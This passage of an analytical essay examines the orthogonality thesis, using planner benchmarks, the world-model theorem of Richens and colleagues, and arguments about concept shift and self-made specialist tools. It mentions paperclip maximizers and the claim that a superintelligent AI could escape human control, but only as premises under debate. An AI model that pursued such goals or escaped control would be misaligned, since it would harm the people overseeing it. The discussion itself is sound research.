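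A third argument concerns the concepts an agent uses to describe its goal. In the delivery example, the goal is for the truck to end up "at A". If the agent discovers that A is two places, a loading yard and a street, the old goal does not specify which one counts. An agent that keeps improving its model of the world will face such choices repeatedly, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts. One commenter replied that the lack of a known method is only weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved.

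*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents a related view, calling evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that scenarios in which a superintelligent AI turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic.

Planners keep the goal separate from the rules, which shows that bounded search does not have to mix goals with knowledge. A user can replace FF with the much stronger LAMA without changing the goal. But planners achieve this separation partly because a person has already chosen the concepts and keeps them fixed. Learned solvers can separate goals from knowledge less cleanly. The original DeepCubeA, for example, needed new training for every new goal.

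Taylor directs these arguments mainly against the strong form of orthogonality, and they cast less doubt on the weak form. Taylor rejects the opposite claim that all highly intelligent agents end up with the same goal, and thinks an agent devoted to paperclips seems possible. Bostrom also accepts that limited resources can affect an agent's goals. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent might drop part of its goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

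### An exact model of the world

One objection to premise 4 is that people supply planners with exact rules, while an agent in the real world has to discover them. The difference is real, but it does not explain why general planners perform worse than specialists, because specialists such as Sokoban solvers and Blocksworld programs receive exact rules too.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also show that a flexible agent cannot do without such knowledge. They study agents that can achieve many goals, each consisting of a series of up to *n* subgoals. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below the best possible. The proof works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Its first action reveals which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the probabilities that govern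 the environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the probability *P* is 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on series of up to 51 subgoals must contain enough information to recover *P* to within 0.1. An agent with a 50% failure rate must still contain enough to recover it to within about 0.14. Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action do not need this information.

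The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that the environment is finite. Under those assumptions, any agent that is good at a wide range of long-term goals has learned something like the rules that a planner is given. Richens and colleagues conclude that building such an agent for the real world is extremely hard, at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Planner results don't account for this difficulty. They do show that an agent needs more than a model, since planners with perfect models can still search very inefficiently.

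The word "intelligence" may also mean something different for planners than for powerful AI. Müller and Cannon find that the orthogonality thesis requires *instrumental* intelligence, while the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control requires *general* intelligence. They conclude that the two claims cannot be premises in the same argument. A classical planner is a clear case of instrumental intelligence because it never evaluates its goal, so it cannot show how an agent that could reconsider its goal would behave.

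### When a different domain is just a different goal

Another objection is that most planner experiments compare domains, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. The specialists' lead in Blocksworld does not come from knowing the goal, and the loss was small in the cube experiment, which did vary the goal.

Richens and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this difference. If two quantities in an environment always change together, an agent can pursue any goal there if it knows how likely each change is after each action, even if it doesn't know which quantity causes the other. If someone then alters the environment, the agent may need that causal knowledge. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

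But the distinction between domains and goals depends on how the environment is defined. A single PDDL file could contain the blocks, the trucks and the Sokoban maze, which would make "build this tower" and "push the boxes onto these squares" two goals in one domain. A general planner would still have the same difficulties with each, and the specialized solvers would still do better. An agent in the physical world is in much the same position, because blocks, trucks and boxes all obey the same laws of physics. For such an agent, some of the measured gaps between domains would become gaps between goals. The objection is right that existing experiments rarely isolate the effect of the goal, but it doesn't follow that the effect would be small for an agent with a wide choice of things to do.

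### Why an agent with one goal still needs generality

The domain-specific solvers in these comparisons also have an unfair advantage because they only have to solve problems in their own domain. An agent that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have to obtain electricity and repair its computer, which a Sokoban solver does not have to do. Arbital points out that the agent would also have a reason to do scientific research.

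Wentworth makes a similar argument about search itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. Each is a new search with its own goal, so a method that accepts many goals is useful even to an agent whose final goal never changes. Thane Ruthenis adds in a comment that agents in the real world often face problems they have never met, and that a memorized response may then be fatal.

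If this is right, an agent needs much of the extra computation that Millidge associates with generality, whatever its final goal. An agent devoted to human welfare and one devoted to paperclips would both need to plan deliveries, negotiate and repair machines. Every broadly capable agent would need extra computation, so this requirement would not especially favour agents with one kind of final goal.

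This reply has a limit, because the agent needs to handle only the subgoals that arise. If a final goal leads to a narrow, repetitive set of tasks, its agent can specialize heavily and save a lot of computation. Final goals could therefore differ in how much generality they require.

### Agents that make their own specialists

An agent could also begin as a general planner and produce specialized knowledge when it needs it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a system as having better *grasp* of a task if it achieves the same result with less work, given the same information. A system with little grasp can still succeed through *grind*, by doing a large amount of work. Some of the knowledge that reduces later work is a by-product of earlier tasks, but an agent can also produce it deliberately. For example, a chess engine can use a table of solved endgames, which can be built more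 efficiently than by playing games.

Sunehag argues that for an agent with limited computation, such a resource is worth building only if it helps enough with later tasks to justify the work of making and maintaining it. Suppose a general planner needs an hour for a task with 50 blocks, and the agent could spend 20 hours writing a specialized program that needs one minute. After 21 such tasks, the program would have saved more time than it took to write. Fewer tasks are needed to justify the program if the planner slows down quickly as tasks grow. If the planner's time doubles with every five blocks, a task with 75 blocks would take it 32 hours, and writing the program would be worthwhile for that task alone.

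DeepSeek R1's heuristics show that existing systems can find specialized knowledge to some extent. But those heuristics did not help in Sokoban, and all six entrants in the 2023 learning track scored below the untrained LAMA planner. An agent therefore cannot count on finding good specialized knowledge, even when it has enough computation to search for it.

With this addition, the argument for premise 5 requires the agent to recognize when general search is failing and to find a better method with an acceptable amount of computation, but no longer requires general search to be nearly as efficient as specialized search. For goals that an agent pursues often or on a large scale, the new requirement is more plausible than the original premise 3. For a difficult goal that comes up only once, the computation used to find a better method is part of the total needed to achieve the goal.
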